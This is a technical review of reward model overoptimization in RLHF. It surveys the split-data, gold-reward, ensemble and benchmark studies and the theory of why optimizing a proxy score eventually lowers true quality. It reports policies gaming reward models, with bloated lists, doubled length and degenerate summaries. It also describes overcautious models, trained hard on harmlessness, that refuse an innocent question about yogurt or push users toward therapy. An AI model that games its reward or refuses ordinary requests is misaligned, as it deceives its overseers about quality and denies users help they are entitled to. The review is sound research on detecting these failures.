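Bai and colleagues call their split-data experiments inconclusive because the train and test models "may exhibit correlated robustness failures". This is likely, since the two halves of the data contained different comparisons but drew on the same pool of labelers and answer sources. At one stage, about 20 people had produced around 80% of the data, so their habits probably shaped both halves. Most of the answers came from 52-billion-parameter models of the same family. The reward models also had the same pretraining and the same further training on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia.

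For example, suppose an answer deserves a score of 1.0. Both reward models overrate it by 0.5 because labelers tended to like its style, and the train model overrates it by another 0.8 because of an accident in its half of the data. The train model then scores it 2.3 and the test model scores it 1.5. Comparing the scores exposes the 0.8 error but not the shared 0.5 error, because the scores would be the same if the answer deserved 1.5 and the models shared no error.

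Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove the general version of this point. Any error common to all the scorers can be relabeled as true quality without changing any score, so analyzing the scores can't reveal it without outside evidence or further assumptions. One stronger model doesn't fully solve the problem, because random noise in its scores looks exactly like an error that all the other models share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside checks of different kinds, such as a program that verifies answers and a held-out judge.

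Adding more reward models doesn't remove a shared error either. If J reward models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the error only as much as this number of independent models would:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, five reward models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has a similar result for policies trained on ensembles. As the ensemble grows, the policy approaches the best possible one if the reward models are unbiased, but if they share a bias, it approaches the one that scores highest on their biased average.

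Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured shared errors directly in *Helping or Herding?*. At Google, they pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained five reward models from each pretrained model on the same preference data. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on validation data, but they gave different scores to answers chosen by best-of-n sampling.

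In one experiment, a reward model with 3 billion parameters picked the best of 64 summaries. It gave its picks an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a summary drawn at random. Reward models with the same pretraining scored the same picks at 2.63, and those with different pretraining scored them at 2.35. Comparison with models that shared its pretraining therefore revealed 0.25 points of inflation, less than half the 0.53 revealed by comparison with the others. Even 0.53 is probably too low, because all the models had the same design, drew on the same body of text and learned from the same labels. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's test may have understated the problem for this reason.

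All the models shared some errors. When the team trained dialogue policies against these reward models, the share of answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% for three of the five models and for the average of all five. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained against the averaged score. Anthropic could hardly have found an error of that kind in its test, because it limited answers to 32 tokens, about two dozen words.

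Averaging did help with errors that differed between models. In best-of-64 sampling, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the starting policy 90% of the time when five differently pretrained models made the choice, compared with 85% when a single model did. But that larger model had been trained on the same preference data. The team found more overoptimization when it used a separate language model, PaLM 2, to judge the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

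Basing the second reward model on another company's language model may not make its errors independent of the first's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models' mistakes are substantially correlated, and more so among more accurate models. The paper tested models on multiple-choice questions and on matching résumés to jobs, not as reward models, but reward models are built from the same kind of language model.

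A held-out reward model can therefore detect errors that come from differences between it and the first model, such as the comparisons, random seed or labelers used in training. If the two scores diverge, at least one is wrong, but agreement can mean either that the answers are good or that both models are wrong in the same way.

### Refusing a question about yogurt

Anthropic's harmlessness data had a flaw that both halves would have shared. Labelers had always picked the more harmful answer, so a model could learn from the data what to avoid but little about how to answer a harmful request thoughtfully. A flat refusal was an easy way to score well. Earlier in the project, many policies had responded to any sign of displeasure by recommending therapy or professional help. The team attributed this to too much optimization for harmlessness and partly fixed it by training on more helpfulness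 prompts.

The same problem appeared in October 2026. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park trained a language model to follow a stated mix of goals, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. A separate reward model scored each goal, and the harmlessness model was trained on Anthropic's published data. When the instructions gave harmlessness a high weight, the resulting language models refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt.

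The training scorer gave these refusals positive scores, while a held-out harmlessness model from another developer gave them negative ones. The difference in sign means little by itself, because the zero point is arbitrary. The stronger evidence is that held-out scores for both harmlessness and helpfulness fell as the policies put more weight on harmlessness.

The disagreement did not show which scorer was wrong, but a person can easily tell, since an ordinary answer about yogurt is no more harmful than a refusal. If Lee and colleagues had instead trained the two models on separate halves of Anthropic's data, the second model would probably have rewarded the refusals too.

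Rewards-in-Context, a method that trains a policy to produce answers with requested scores, did well when scored by the reward models used in training but fell far behind the reinforcement learning methods when scored by the held-out models. Lee and colleagues suggest that it had learned to reproduce the behavior of the training models. Their own method came first under both sets of scores.

### Checking the scorers against people

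A more direct approach is to test a reward model on human choices before relying on it. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, did this in June 2026 for two Bradley-Terry reward models that they used to compare 18 language models. One was a private model from Arena, the company behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, trained on more than five million human comparisons. The other was a smaller public model from Skywork. The team measured how often each gave the higher score to the answer a person had chosen:

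| Type of prompt | Arena's model | Public model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Math | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday questions | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The samples were small, with 376 pairs for everyday questions and 120 for math, so sampling error could move most of these figures by 4 to 8 points. They also exclude pairs the person called a tie, which makes the task easier. Arena's model may have had a further advantage if its training data came from users of the same site. Even so, it was clearly better on everyday questions, and the public model's 57% on coding is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

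These differences strongly affected how the language models ranked. When Li and colleagues ranked the 18 models using only reward model scores, the rankings from Arena's model correlated at 0.85 to 0.87 with the site's public leaderboards for coding, math and expert questions, while the public model's rankings correlated at 0.25 to 0.54. On everyday questions, the two reward models' rankings correlated at only 0.25 with each other. Without the human comparisons, a developer would have known that the two reward models disagreed but not which one to trust.

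The team also combined each reward model's scores with results from tests that have correct answers, such as math problems and programming tasks. The two resulting rankings correlated at 0.84 to 0.99. They agreed partly because both included the same test results, but those results also provide evidence that doesn't depend on either reward model. Everyday questions have no such tests, so human choices are the main check available.

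A check like this can become outdated once training begins. The people in this sample compared ordinary answers from the site, and either reward model might do worse on answers from a policy trained against it. Testing this requires new human comparisons of that policy's answers, like those Anthropic collected each week.

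## The gold reward model experiments: how optimization separates the score from its target

In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize a policy against a reward model before people stopped liking the results. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model with different values of the KL penalty constant β, so some were optimized much more strongly than others. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written reference summaries.

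With light optimization, labelers liked the summaries more. With further optimization, they liked the summaries less than the scores predicted, and eventually they liked them less as the scores rose. OpenAI's blog post about the project, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, gives an example. In the original Reddit post, an athletic 28-year-old asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. The overoptimized summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", invents "logistics reasons" for the delay and ends in profanity.

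The best summaries had a predicted reward at roughly the 99th percentile of the human-written reference summaries. The predicted reward was therefore a useful guide until the policy's summaries outscored nearly all of the reference summaries.

The same thing happened with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. The team used best-of-n sampling, with n as high as 2,048, to pick summaries by ROUGE or by a reward model's score. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under the reward model, so the reward model was the better target.

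### Replacing people with a reward model

Tracing this rise and fall precisely takes many human judgments, because the differences are small and each level of optimization needs its own comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the truth, or gold reward. They trained smaller reward models to learn that score from comparisons, then optimized the smaller models' scores, called proxy rewards. Because the gold reward was correct by definition, any disagreement between the two was the proxy's error, whereas in Anthropic's split-data test either reward model could have been wrong.

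A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as preferred. The team generated 100,000 comparisons this way and held out 10% for validation. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each one, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, they usually set the KL penalty to zero. To make the scores comparable, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

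The team measured optimization by KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, a formula from the summarization project gives it directly:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, let u be the share of the starting policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has probability density n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the chosen answers, which is ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

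Best-of-1,000 sampling therefore has a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats, and best-of-60,000 about 10. Each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats. The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the formula as an upper bound.

### The fitted curves

As optimization increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gold score R well. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence:

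best-of-n sampling: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and vary with the proxy's size and training data. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how fast the gains shrink.

For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to n of about 147. The gain is 1.0 at the peak, 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000. Under this formula, the whole gain disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of that formula's peak.

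The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula's predictions held up. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the starting point, so it probably fails for very small changes to the policy.

Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimization. In the reinforcement learning runs, the same coefficient *a* fitted every proxy size, while *b* fell as the proxies grew. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This comparison covers only two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues caution that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. A more capable policy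 might not follow these curves.

KL divergence was a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it to achieve the same gain. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be much too loose or too strict for the other. The methods looked much more alike when the team plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues had found that labelers judged summaries from the two methods to be about equally good at the same average reward.

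Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested direct preference optimization and two related methods on the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates again rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting model. When the limit on KL divergence was loose, the policies did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally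 well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact equation.

### New comparisons and repeated ones

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Above that number, all improved with more data, and larger proxies generally improved faster.

One possible explanation was that small datasets simply gave the proxies too few training steps. To check, Gao and colleagues trained some proxies on 2,000 comparisons four times over and others on 8,000 comparisons once, so that both groups took the same number of steps:

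| Training data | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

A model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.693. Training the proxy reward models for four passes over the same data left the gold score after optimization unchanged, while four times as much data raised it substantially. The proxies needed information about more answers, which repetition could not supply. The extra passes did no visible harm, possibly because the labels contained no random errors to memorize.

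The threshold of 2,000 is probably not a general rule. Larger proxies did not reach it noticeably sooner than small ones. Gao and colleagues say this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be specific to their setup.

They also asked whether validation loss alone determines how well a reward model withstands optimization. If it does, a small model trained on a lot of data and a large one trained on less should withstand optimization equally well when their losses are equal. They found only "some weak evidence" for this. The 2023 ensemble experiments seem to be an exception, because the model with the highest loss withstood optimization.

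### Random errors are not enough

In the simplest model of a flawed score, the proxy score is the true score plus random noise that has nothing to do with the answer's quality. If both are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the expected true score is:

expected true score = proxy score × (true variance) / (true variance + noise variance)

With a true variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, an answer with a proxy score of 3 has an expected true score of 2. The other point is, on average, noise, because answers get high proxy scores partly by being good and partly by being overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

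Noise of this kind makes optimization less effective but not harmful. In this example, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 has an average proxy score of about 3.97 and an average true score of about 2.65. Selecting by true score instead would give an average of 3.24. Because the expected true score is always two-thirds of the proxy score, raising the proxy score also raises the expected true score, so the falls in true score in the experiments must have another cause.

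Gao and colleagues point out that noise with a different distribution could produce a fall in the true score. If the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, an extremely high score is more likely to come from one of those errors than from a superb answer, so the expected true score can fall back toward the average. But it can't fall below the average as long as the errors are unrelated to quality, because a better answer is still at least as likely to get the highest score. Independent noise therefore can't explain a policy that ends up worse than it started.

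Gao and colleagues attribute the erosion of gains, the b in their formulas, mainly to the policy writing answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better within the data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps. The team had seen optimized policies write very long answers in other experiments. They attribute part of the early gap between proxy and gold scores to noise, but they did not test the two causes separately.

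If this is right, collecting new comparisons during training should help. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of dividing training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If a and b stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up to d, the final gold score rises by b × d × ln k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.69 × b × d. This estimate supports Anthropic's practice of retraining every week, but it comes from the fitted curve rather than an experiment. The formula must also stop holding when the rounds become very short.

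### How much more data can buy

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

√(the smaller of KL and ln M)

The theory behind it treats the true scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. This assumption leads to two limits.

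- **Optimization.** A policy within K nats of its starting model can gain at most σ × √(2K). For best-of-1,000 sampling, this comes to 3.44σ, a little above the 3.24σ that a perfect scorer would achieve.
- **Data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model they contain no information about any others. The best a policy can do is to find the best of the answers that labelers compared, and the highest of many normal draws rises very slowly as their number grows. The limit is σ × √(2 × ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all answers that are suitable for a given prompt.

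Increasing the data from 10,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises ln M from 9.2 to 13.8. If we ignore constants, this raises the data limit by only about 22%, and raising it another 22% would mean increasing the data to a billion comparisons. If we include the constants and p is 1%, the step from 10,000 to 1,000,000 raises the limit by about 37%, which is still small for a hundredfold increase in data.

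The law also gives a rough guide to how hard to optimize, which is that the KL divergence should grow in line with ln M. A policy that stays much closer to its starting model than this wastes some of the data, while one that moves much further risks overoptimization with no prospect of a larger gain.

The theory leaves out the fact that real reward models generalize, so comparisons between some answers carry information about others. Experiments are therefore needed to check it. The team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, the team tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score.

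For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Returns to M clearly diminish, but the exact form is less certain. Plain ln M explained 99.0% and did slightly better than its square root when the labels were noisy, while the square root of ln M had a small but statistically significant advantage for the larger proxies. The smallest dataset was well below Gao's threshold of 2,000 comparisons but still fell on a smooth curve, so that threshold may not apply to newer models.

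The experiment also increased the number of prompts along with the number of comparisons. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement probably came from the greater variety of prompts, so a developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less. The paper leaves tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

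### When a flawed score does no harm

A reward model can be wrong without optimization against it ever lowering the true score. Wahi gives the simplest case, a proxy that always equals the true score plus a constant. The constant doesn't change how responses are ranked, so it doesn't affect best-of-n sampling.

Khalaf and colleagues proved more generally that, under fairly mild conditions, the true score can change direction at most once as n increases. It may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. In their abstract, they call the rise and fall "inevitable", which overstates the theorem because it also allows a steady rise.

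At large n, best-of-n sampling picks almost only answers at the very top of the proxy's ranking, so the true score depends on their quality. More sampling keeps helping if quality improves all the way up the ranking, but the true score eventually falls if the top few percent contain bad answers that the proxy badly overrates. The proxy can easily have high validation accuracy despite these errors, because ordinary comparisons contain few such answers.

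Developers can't find the turning point from the proxy scores alone. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for calculating the best n, but it needs true scores for a sample of answers. They suggest getting these from a stronger and more expensive judge.

Overoptimization also seems to depend on how consistent the labels are. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained policies on comparisons from three sources: crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a simulated crowd of 13 differently prompted language models, with 25% of the simulated crowd's choices reversed at random. They judged each policy by the same kind of preferences it was trained on. Win rates rose and then fell with the crowdworkers and the simulated crowd, but the researchers found no overoptimization with the single GPT-4 prompt in the range they tested.

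Increasing n from 16 to 1,024 did not improve the win rate with crowdworkers. Both settings won about 51% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, against 44% for the starting policy. The GPT-4 results would have suggested that best-of-1,024 was much better than reinforcement learning, but the human results strongly contradicted this.

Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which is then easier to exploit. A single crowdworker's choice differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, while the equivalent figure for GPT-4 was 10%. But inconsistency can't be the whole explanation, because Gao's gold reward model was perfectly consistent and the gold score still fell. His proxies were all smaller than the gold model, some 2,000 times smaller, so they may have been unable to learn its score accurately even from consistent labels.

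### One scalar in place of a population

A more serious limitation of these experiments is that the gold reward is itself a Bradley-Terry score, so its labels contain no cycles and don't reflect groups of people with opposed tastes. A large enough proxy with enough data could in principle reproduce the gold reward exactly, but no amount of data would let a single score reproduce the preferences of a population that disagrees. The experiments measure how much is lost when one scalar is learned from another, but not whatever was lost when InstructGPT's reward model reduced its labelers' preferences to a scalar.

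Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want is a further source of overoptimization, and they call its absence from their experiments the main limitation of their work. They also note that reward models may be substantially correlated with each other. Their gold and proxy models all used the GPT-3 design, and exploiting an error common to both would not have lowered the gold score.

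In one of the paper's examples, the gold reward model scored a wrong answer above the correct one. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The smallest n at which the proxy selected the correct answer, a sponge, was 10, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 the proxy selected a rambling answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it selected an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.55. One riddle is little evidence about the average, but it shows that a rising gold score doesn't guarantee better answers.

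The rise and fall also appears when people or a program, rather than a reward model, judge the outputs. It showed up in labelers' judgments in the summarization project and in crowdworkers' judgments in AlpacaFarm. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school math problems whose answers a program can check. As n increased, standard best-of-n sampling first solved more problems and then fewer.

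These results make it likely that the general pattern applies to human preferences, but the peak has to be located again for each reward model, policy and group of people. The human studies reported average preferences, and an average win rate can stay flat while one group of labelers finds the answers improving and another finds them getting worse.

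## Does benchmark accuracy pick the reward model that leads to better answers?

Developers can only find out how well a reward model works in training by using it to train a policy and asking people to judge the policy's answers. Few can afford to do this for every reward model they might use, so they usually compare reward models by accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers already marked as better or worse. This only helps if the reward models that do well on the benchmark also lead to better answers.

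RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, has been the most widely used benchmark. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse answer, and covers chat, safety and reasoning. The RewardBench paper called for more research on whether high scores lead to good results in RLHF.

### A test with human votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes to test whether benchmark accuracy picks the reward model that leads to better answers. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 comparisons in which Chatbot Arena users chose between answers from 20 language models. It also contains 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, with 32 sampled answers to each. The paper reports that 6,120 people made the human comparisons, but an appendix gives the same number for voters in the later test, so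 one of the two is probably a mistake.

The team then trained nine policies that differed only in the reward model used to train them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the answers, and for each prompt the team paired the highest-scoring answer with another of the 16. They trained each policy on one reward model's pairs, using direct preference optimization. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the policies' answers without knowing which model had produced them, and cast 12,190 votes.

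The choice of reward model made a modest difference. The highest-rated policy had an Elo rating of 1216 and the lowest-rated 1172, so people would prefer the best policy's answer to the worst's about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the starting model, which was rated 1178, though these differences were within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy.

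Accuracy on the human comparisons was the best predictor of these ratings. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77, which rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weakest types of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. The paper's scores for the nine reward models across all prompts give a slightly lower correlation for accuracy and much lower ones for most other measures:

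| Measure of the reward model | Correlation with the policy's Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on human comparisons | 0.71 |
| Accuracy at picking correct answers, all subjects | 0.60 |
| Accuracy at picking correct answers, math only | 0.75 |
| Share of language model pairs it confidently tells apart | 0.40 |
| Match between its win rates for language models and people's | 0.33 |
| Agreement with people's confident rankings of language models | 0.12 |
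| Match between its ranking of the 20 language models and people's (Spearman) | −0.05 |

These figures are very uncertain because they come from only nine reward models. The 95% confidence interval around 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. Two reward models called Athene, which several of the paper's authors helped build, came first and second in both accuracy and policy rating. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.28.

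Individual cases also show that accuracy is only loosely connected to better answers. A reward model called OffsetBias was 59.1% accurate on the human comparisons, slightly below the 59.8% achieved by always preferring the longer answer, yet the policy trained with it gained 22 Elo points over the starting model. One of Skywork's reward models was 62.4% accurate, but its policy gained nothing.

A reward model can rank language models well even if it often picks the wrong answer in individual comparisons, which helps explain the last row of the table. Another Skywork model had the lowest accuracy of the nine, at 56.6%, but ranked the 20 language models best, with a correlation of 0.95. Each language model appeared in about 1,600 comparisons, so many of the reward model's errors averaged out. They don't average out in the same way when a policy learns from individual choices. LMArena's *A New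 Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training, and rank correlation to choose one for comparing language models.

Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the policies' ratings. This doesn't mean that lower scores predict better policies in general, because the team had picked popular reward models that already did well on RewardBench, so the test covered only a narrow range of high scores. Developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues later found that scores on RewardBench and its successor agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, which they took as a possible sign of such tuning.

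The experiment also put little optimization pressure on the reward models. Each one scored a fixed set of answers from the starting model, so the policy could not find new answers that the reward model overrated. Frick and colleagues warn that a reward model may need different qualities for reinforcement learning.

### Ten reward models with deliberate errors

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, did test reinforcement learning, with reward models in place of people. They trained ten reward models from the same language model and reversed a different share of the training labels for each. Each of the ten then took a turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, the team measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

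share of possible gain = (gold reward after optimizing the proxy − starting gold reward) / (gold reward after optimizing the gold reward itself − starting gold reward)

The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. More accurate proxies usually did better, but proxies with similar accuracy often had very different results.

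Accuracy would settle the matter if a proxy's only errors were independent, normally distributed noise, because it would then fix s, the share of any gain on the proxy that carries over to the gold reward:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π

An accuracy of 80% then implies an s of 0.65. The results did not follow this curve closely. With one gold reward, more optimization did almost no harm, but with another, the gold reward eventually fell for nearly every proxy, including some of similar accuracy. Accuracy measures how often a reward model is wrong, but not whether its errors affect the answers the policy will later write.

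The choice of test prompts strongly affected how well accuracy predicted results. Accuracy on math prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on math, compared with 0.29 for accuracy on ordinary chat prompts. Matching the subject did not help in the same way for reinforcement learning, where the correlation for math was only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because prompts of different types influence one another during training.

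The quality of the test answers mattered more than which language model wrote them. Comparisons between middling and poor answers were most useful for predicting best-of-n results, while comparisons between very good and middling answers were most useful for predicting reinforcement learning results. This is probably because reinforcement learning improves the policy's answers further, so more of the answers the reward model scores are good.

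Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlations for accuracy by only 0.02 to 0.03. With the same number of simulated human judgments, extra answers had no significant benefit for reinforcement learning.

The experiment probably makes accuracy look more useful than it is in practice. The ten reward models had the same design and starting point, and differed mainly in how many random errors their labels contained. Reward models from different developers also differ in their biases, which accuracy is less likely to capture.

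### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 (2025) has 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users and not previously published. For most prompts, the reward model has to score a correct answer higher than three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts its best-of-n results. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average test result of its picks was 0.87. This is strong evidence from a large sample, but it mainly concerns correctness, because most of the seven tests have right answers, in subjects such as math, code and general knowledge, and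 none used human votes.

The team also trained the same language model by reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with very low benchmark scores led to worse policies than the others did. Those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, with averages of around 60, so the benchmark could not identify the best of them.

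Some high-scoring reward models did much worse in training. This happened when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, and when the reward model had learned from different prompts than the policy was training on. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve a Tulu 3 8B policy, even though both models descend from the same base model. This result held with a second setting of the KL penalty, and the problem did not show up on other benchmarks either.

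### Telling the policy's own answers apart

A reward model might suit one policy and not another because it gives all of the second policy's answers nearly the same score. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's average and lowers the rest. If three answers score 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99, the reward model may have ranked them perfectly, but the policy learns little from such small differences.

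Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own answers. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to:

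(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result applies to both the gold reward and the proxy, no matter how accurate the reward model is.

Multiplying every score by ten raises the variance a hundredfold, so the team put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them. On that scale, a low variance means the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers this policy is likely to write, even if its scores for other answers differ clearly.

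In their main experiment, the team trained a small language model (2.8 billion parameters) and used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward. They made a perfectly accurate proxy by shrinking the gaps between gold scores without changing their order, which left a variance of 0.11. A proxy trained on the policy's own answers had a variance of 0.63 but ranked only 66% of pairs of those answers correctly. Training on the less accurate proxy raised the gold reward much faster. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy worked better than training on the gold reward. With longer training, the gains from proxies leveled off sooner and could reverse.

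After one pass, reward variance correlated with the gain in gold reward at 0.83, while accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy correlated best, at 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, and the negative correlation is partly due to the artificial proxy, which the team designed to be both accurate and slow. The experiment shows that high accuracy isn't enough, but not that it is harmful.

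High variance isn't enough to produce better answers either. In a second experiment with several policies and four public reward models, one reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and policies trained on it made the largest gains on its own score. The gold reward did not rise correspondingly because that reward model was inaccurate. The best reward model varied from policy to policy.

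Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so none of this affects it. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. This helps explain why accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than reinforcement learning results in both Wen's and Malik's experiments.

### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show that some wrong rankings have almost no effect on training and others speed it up.

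A scoring error is usually harmless if the answer still scores below the policy's average, because training will make that answer less likely anyway. The exception is when the answer is actually the best one. An error also matters little if the policy almost never writes that answer.

The helpful errors involve mediocre answers. In the simplified policy that the team analyzes, training pushes each answer up or down by this amount:

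push = probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose the best answer scores 1 and has a 5% chance of appearing, a mediocre answer scores 0.8 and has a 50% chance, and all other answers score −1. The average score is 0, so the push is 0.05 toward the best answer and 0.40 toward the mediocre one. The policy moves toward the mediocre answer and can stay there for a long time.

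If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average drops to −0.9. The push on the best answer rises to 0.095 and the push on the mediocre answer becomes −0.05, so the policy moves directly to the best answer. The team saw both outcomes in a simulation with these numbers. For the same reason, a middling score for a bad but common answer can slow training, even if the score is too low for the policy to settle on that answer.

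To test the idea on real language models, the team trained four policies with between 1 and 3 billion parameters, using 13 reward models for each, with ArmoRM again as the gold reward. They measured accuracy on UltraFeedback, the source of the training prompts, and on RewardBench 2. Their results give these approximate rank correlations between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in gold reward:

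| Policy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | −0.11 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | −0.21 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The team also tried a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking when the worse answer scores below the policy's average. This version usually predicted the gains better, but its correlations were still below 0.4.

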